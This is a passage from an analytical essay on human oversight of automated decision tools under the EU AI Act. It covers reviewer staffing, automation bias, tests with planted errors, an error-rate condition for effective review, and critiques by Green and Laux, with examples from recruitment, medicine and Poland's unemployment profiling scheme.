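The scheme ended for other reasons. The ministry kept the scoring secret until the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, won access to it in court. The Polish Ombudsman then took the scheme to the Constitutional Tribunal. In *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), the judges unanimously struck down one provision because it conflicted with the constitution's rules on personal data and on what ministers may regulate. They left the provision in force for another 12 months. Tarkowski's *Poland* summarises the ruling as requiring a better legislative basis for the system. The judges accepted the lack of a separate appeal. The Supreme Audit Office also found it discriminatory to exclude the third group from help, and the government withdrew the scheme in 2019.

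A points table this simple might not count as AI under the AI Act. But a recruiter who has to justify every disagreement in writing while his manager watches the numbers is in much the same position as the Polish counsellors.

### How many reviewers a tool needs

Suppose a recruitment agency uses the ranking tool for 240 files a day and a careful review takes 10 minutes per file, or 2,400 minutes in total. After breaks, meetings and emails, a reviewer has perhaps 400 usable minutes a day, so the agency needs six reviewers. If it employs only two, they have 3 minutes 20 seconds per file, which is shorter than the average interview in the Polish job centres.

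Six reviewers is also the minimum, because if one is ill, the other five have 8 minutes 20 seconds per file instead of 10 minutes. The 10-minute figure should come from a trial in which experienced recruiters read files without seeing the tool's score, since people who already know the score will probably read faster.

An agency with two reviewers may be tempted to save time on easy files. If the reviewers spend the full 10 minutes on each of 60 difficult files, they have 67 seconds for each of the other 180. Someone also has to decide which files are difficult. If the tool sorts them by its confidence score, the files it misreads with high confidence will get only 67 seconds of review.

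The agency could also check a random sample, which the EDPS accepts can be practical where volumes are high. But, like the weekly sample of rejected files, this catches mistakes late, and people outside the sample may never learn that the tool got their case wrong. An agency that cannot afford six reviewers could put only 80 files a day through the tool. Otherwise it should admit that it automates most of its decisions and check whether Article 22 allows that.

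### Why reviewers stop reviewing

Having enough reviewers does not guarantee that they review decisions properly. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish scheme, finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology shaped how staff oversaw the program, whereas earlier research had concentrated on people's cognitive limits. A deployer can change several of these factors, starting with the workload.

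Even well-chosen reviewers can end up approving files without proper review if managers reward speed. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and sent out debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but, as the EDPS recounts, many passed them on without proper review because their targets favoured volume over accuracy. The recruitment agency should therefore not set targets for the number of approvals. It should also set the tool to release only as many files each day as its reviewers can read, so that files wait longer when two reviewers are away instead of getting a shorter review.

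Reviewers also give up if they have no power to refuse. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied. The agency can avoid this by letting a reviewer's refusal take effect at once. A manager who wants to side with the tool can still reverse the refusal, but must give written reasons and sign for the result.

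Fear of blame can make even a reviewer with full authority hesitate to overrule the tool. If a new employee performs badly, a recruiter who followed the ranking can say that the tool recommended her, while one who overruled it is responsible for the mistake. The agency could reduce this imbalance by asking reviewers to briefly explain their disagreements and a random sample of their agreements. It should also promise not to punish reasonable overrides that turn out to be wrong, and managers have to keep that promise even when the mistake is expensive.

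Reviewers may also take the blame for following the tool. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The operator protects a system he had little control over by taking the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. At the agency with two reviewers, the log might show that one of them approved a discriminatory rejection at 4:42 p.m., but not that he had 3 minutes 20 seconds for the file, or who decided that two reviewers were enough. Green (2022) makes the related criticism that human oversight lets vendors and public agencies shirk accountability.

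The EDPS recommends looking for the root cause of a failure in the design of the tools, alerts and procedures before blaming the operator. To make this possible, the agency should log the number of files and reviewers for each day alongside the approvals, and name the manager responsible for staffing. A reviewer who had plenty of time but watched videos instead would still be at fault.

Some reviewers have the time and authority to disagree but see the tool's answer too early. A recruiter who opens a file marked "rank 143" will probably look for reasons why it belongs there. He should record his own view before seeing the ranking, as some radiologists do with AI-assisted scans. With 400 applicants this may take too long, but he could read 15 randomly chosen files before opening the ranking. If he would invite two people the tool placed below 100th, he has good reason to distrust the rest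 of the list. The method only works if the software hides the ranking until he has finished, because a busy recruiter will otherwise look.

The last cause, loss of skill, takes longer to appear. Someone who has used a tool for years may no longer be able to do the job without it, and so may not notice when it is wrong. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. After the introduction, the doctors used AI in only some examinations. The study compared the examinations they did without AI in the three months after the introduction with those from the three months before. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

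Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

It is less certain that AI caused the drop, because the study was observational and something else may have changed between the two periods. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, and the doctors may instead have been less attentive when they knew the AI was off. Either lost skill or inattention would be a problem for oversight, since a less attentive doctor also misses growths.

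The usual remedy is regular practice without the tool. Doctors can practise on recorded examinations where the right answer is known, since a hospital may not want to withhold useful AI from patients. At the recruitment agency, each reviewer could handle one vacancy every few months without any ranking, and a colleague could draw up a second shortlist for comparison. New recruiters need this most, because they may otherwise never learn to judge a CV by themselves. The practice time comes out of each reviewer's 400 usable minutes, so the agency may need a seventh reviewer.

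## Testing whether human control is meaningful

A firm that has complied with Article 26 can show who its overseer is, what training he has had and how much time he gets, but it still doesn't know whether his oversight makes applicants better off. To find out, it needs to decide what counts as real control and test for it.

### What "meaningful" means

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. A soldier who presses a button whenever a computer proposes a target, but knows nothing about the target, is in the loop, yet few people would say he controls the weapon. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful control, called tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that its behaviour changes when they do. Tracing requires that the system's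 conduct lead back to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

A recruiter who approves every ranking contributes nothing to tracking. A diploma misread by the tool is a good reason to move the applicant up, but he would have approved the list with or without the mistake. The tool may respond to some good reasons without his help, such as whether a driver has a licence. Tracing also fails if he doesn't know what the score measures and thinks he is only passing on the computer's decision, even if the log names him. The head of personnel who chose the tool might satisfy the tracing condition instead, provided she understands the tool's weaknesses and accepts responsibility for the results.

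The approvals alone do not show that control has failed. Baum and Laux point out that someone who watches and lets a sound output pass can still be overseeing the system, if she would have stopped a bad one. Whether the recruiter's control is meaningful depends on what she would do if the tool were wrong, and we cannot learn that from a log of approvals.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a list that is easier to apply at work. They use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

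- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not give her this power, and neither does a working one if her managers ignore objections by default.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out. She may lose this ability if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
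- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk. An HR manager who must invite only the best candidates may not want to correct an unfair ranking if that means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

The first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, according to Sterz and colleagues. So a reviewer with no time to read a file and no power to refuse is not responsible for failing to stop a bad rejection, even if she signed it. Overseers seem to feel this lack of responsibility themselves. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash than those with one.

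The fourth condition goes beyond Article 26, which does not require overseers to want to find mistakes. A recruiter who gets a bonus for filling vacancies quickly could meet all the article's requirements and still prefer not to look for mistakes.

### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking human oversight. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the overseer has had training, has been told about automation bias and has a stop button. This is cheap and quick, but it mostly records what the firm has done and gives little evidence of what the overseer can do. In a 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Laux gives the example of an employer who hands an employee two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then ticks the box for instruction. To know whether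 the instructions worked, the employer would have to test the employee afterwards.

In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while testers record whether the overseers notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. A firm can also use such tests to compare two interfaces. But it needs people who know how to run them, and the results from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often a firm should repeat the test, and whether it should do so after a software update or when staff change.

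Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by running an experiment only when the checklist gives no clear result. This would save money, but a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, as with the two sheets of paper. It seems better to choose the method according to the stakes, so that a tool that can deprive people of a job or a loan is tested in an experiment even if every box is ticked.

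Even a good experiment needs a pass mark, and nobody has agreed on one. Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't specify whether catching 60% of errors is enough, and Sterz and colleagues explicitly leave the question open. The pass mark must also differ between uses such as insulin pumps and CV screening. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, particularly if a firm may explain afterwards why its arrangement was the best possible. Recording the pass mark before the test would at least prevent the firm from choosing a standard to fit its results.

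### Planted errors and two reviewers

The most direct test is to plant errors, as AESIA recommends for countering automation bias. The tester mixes files with known answers into the reviewer's normal work. The tool's output is correct in some of these files and wrong in others, and the tester counts how many of the errors the reviewer catches.

In recruitment, people can disagree about the right answer, so the tester should plant errors that nobody would defend, such as a high ranking for a driver without a licence. But a recruiter who catches all of these errors may still overlook discrimination, which is rarely visible in a single file. To test for discrimination, the firm could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's gender or nationality and compare the outcomes.

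The tester must also include enough sound outputs, because reviewers can do damage by reversing them. Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 files in which the tool has made 50 errors:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the tool | 50 | 50 |
| Errors corrected | 20 | 40 |
| Sound results wrongly reversed | 30 | 10 |
| Files overridden | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| Errors after review | 60 | 20 |

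Reviewers A and B both override 5% of files, but Reviewer A leaves the applicants worse off than the tool alone would, while Reviewer B removes more than half of the errors. A manager who looks only at the override rate cannot tell them apart. A rate near zero, as in the Polish job centres, is a reason to investigate, but a higher rate does not prove that oversight is good.

The general condition is simple. Let e be the tool's error rate, h the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly reverses. After review, the error rate is e·(1−h) + (1−e)·f. This is lower than e only if

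e·h > (1−e)·f

For Reviewer A, e·h is 0.05 × 0.40, or 2%, while (1−e)·f is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%, so the review introduces more errors than it corrects. For Reviewer B, the figures are 4% and 1%. Because sound results outnumber errors by 19 to 1, a reviewer who catches 40% of the errors will still increase the number of errors overall by reversing more than about 2% of the sound results.

The condition becomes harder to meet as tools improve. If the vendor cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%, the tool makes 10 errors in 1,000 files. If Reviewer B works as before, she corrects 8 of them but wrongly reverses about 10 sound results. That leaves roughly 12 errors, slightly more than the tool would make alone, so the firm should repeat the test after a major update.

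The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. A firm may reasonably accept a few unnecessary interviews to avoid rejecting a good applicant because of her foreign diploma. In that case, it should weight the two kinds of error differently and set the weights before it sees the results.

A small test gives an imprecise estimate of how often a reviewer catches errors. If a reviewer catches 8 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. Even a test of this size takes ten working days if the reviewer handles 40 files a day and one file in 20 contains a planted error. Firms using the same tool could pool their results, but the pooled results would describe reviewers in general rather than each firm's own. Between tests, a firm can at least check whether reviewers open the files. The personnel-selection experiment *Check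 the box!* found that how intensively people verified the tool's output affected the quality of their decisions.

### What experiments have found

Tests with planted errors have produced worrying results in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A useful product would make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, so these figures do not show how often radiologists make mistakes in practice. But rarer errors may be harder to notice.

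Training in AI does not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors. Those who received some flawed recommendations from a language model scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, against 84.9% for those who received error-free ones.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment closer to the recruiter's job. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well in an earlier task. One group decided alone. A second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality,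 and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove the bias in favour of Germans.

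Yet the professionals often went against the AI. Even when its overall grade for one applicant was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. A firm that saw its recruiters disagree with a tool this often might conclude that oversight was working well, even though the tool was still biasing their choices against women.

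The experiment described applicants in short lists of characteristics, whereas a real recruiter has a CV and an interview. But the follow-up interviews suggest a problem that more information about applicants would not fix. Participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the system. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough and recommends continuous monitoring of outcomes. For the logistics firm, this means comparing invitation rates for men and women, and for different nationalities, after the recruiter has made his choices.

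A study of knee scans had more hopeful results. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians to look for a torn ligament in 200 scans, once with AI and once without, in random order and at least 14 days apart. Beforehand, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of correct and incorrect AI diagnoses and warned them not to rely on the system completely.

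Clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it. The AI corrected a clinician's mistake in 833 of the 8,000 readings and turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one in 132. Those 132 made up 45.5% of the remaining errors, and even specialists were affected.

The study also gives the figures needed to apply the formula. The AI was wrong in about 9.1% of readings, and the clinicians still gave the right answer in about two thirds of these. When the AI was right, they went wrong in fewer than 1% of readings. They therefore corrected the AI's errors in about 6.1% of all readings (e·h) and introduced errors of their own in about 0.6% ((1−e)·f), which cut the error rate from 9.1% for the AI alone to 3.6%. Judged by errors alone, this was effective oversight, although many people would call it a case of automation bias. Both descriptions can be true, because reviewers can sometimes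 be misled by the AI and still correct far more errors than they introduce.

In interviews afterwards, clinicians denied that the AI had misled them. A firm will therefore learn little by asking its overseers whether they rely on the tool too much. Wang and colleagues propose hiding the AI's diagnosis on scans where it is more likely to mislead than to help. They estimate that this would reduce automation bias by 41.7%, but they calculated the figure by recombining the two rounds and did not test the idea on clinicians.

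### Green's case against relying on overseers

Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without precisely defining it. Green argues that they all rest on the untested assumption that people can do the oversight asked of them.

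Most of the evidence he cites suggests that people cannot oversee algorithms effectively. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often depart from the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, but they typically do so harmfully, by detaining people whom the tool recommended for release. Both the police and the judges had the power to override the algorithm, which many policies treat as central to oversight.

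Green's second objection is that requiring human oversight makes flawed tools look acceptable. Wisconsin's Supreme Court acknowledged that COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, was imperfect, but allowed courts to use it in sentencing as long as judges exercised discretion. If judges cannot reliably correct the scores, the court approved COMPAS on a condition that does not make it safer.

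Green wants government agencies to carry the burden of proof before they adopt an algorithm, but he does not want to abolish human oversight or ban all government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. An algorithm that violates fundamental rights or does not suit the decision would be unacceptable regardless of oversight. The agency would then publish its justification, and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Walter (2023) similarly argues in a policy brief on the AI Act that human overseers should be used only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

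The knee study shows that people can sometimes oversee AI effectively, and Green himself cites an American child-welfare tool whose errors staff often managed to override. But success is hard to predict. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which people working with AI did worse overall than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do worse where the AI was better than the people, yet the knee study found a large gain in that situation. This variation seems to be the best argument for Green's burden of proof, because an agency cannot tell from the literature whether human oversight will improve its own results.

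Public approval makes less sense for a logistics firm than for a government agency. The firm could still follow the first half of the proposal by testing its recruiters with the tool before buying it. Article 14, however, does not expressly require anyone to show beforehand that the recruiter will catch the tool's errors.

### Planning for overseers who fail

In a 2023 article on "institutionalised distrust", Laux proposes keeping human overseers but designing the institutions around them on the assumption that they will sometimes fail. He takes the idea from democracies, which guard against incompetent or dishonest officials by making them give reasons, limiting their terms and powers, having them decide together and letting courts review their decisions. At a recruitment agency, reviewers could rotate between tools and decide difficult cases in pairs.

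Such checks address bad incentives as well as lack of skill, whereas training alone doesn't address incentives. But Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, observe that further review can catch the mistakes of fallible reviewers, though not failures that reviewers lack the understanding to find. If nobody at the agency knows that the tool misreads certain diplomas, two reviewers will miss the problem as easily as one. Laux's design therefore complements Green's demand for evidence rather than replacing it.

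### The value of a human decision

Another reason to involve people does not depend on accuracy, so counting errors would not measure its benefits. Someone whose livelihood is at stake may want a person to consider her case, answer her questions and be able to change the result. Green acknowledges that people find evaluation by algorithms dehumanising, and that decisions involving ethics and context call for human judgement. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, treats fairness partly as accountability and empathy.

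Human review can give an applicant accuracy and respect only if someone really considers her case. If a recruiter only clicked "approve", an email saying that he reviewed her application gives her neither. Even careful review can make decisions less accurate. Reviewer A may read every file with care and sympathy, but she still adds ten errors per 1,000 files, harming some applicants whom the tool had judged correctly.

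It may be better to put more of the human effort where the applicant can take part. The woman ranked 143rd knows what her diploma is worth, and a recruiter who has her explanation is much more likely to find the error than one searching 400 files. Green objects that a right to human review after the decision burdens people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use that right. The firm can reduce this burden by stating in the rejection email what the tool read from her CV and giving her a week to correct it before the firm fills the interview slots.
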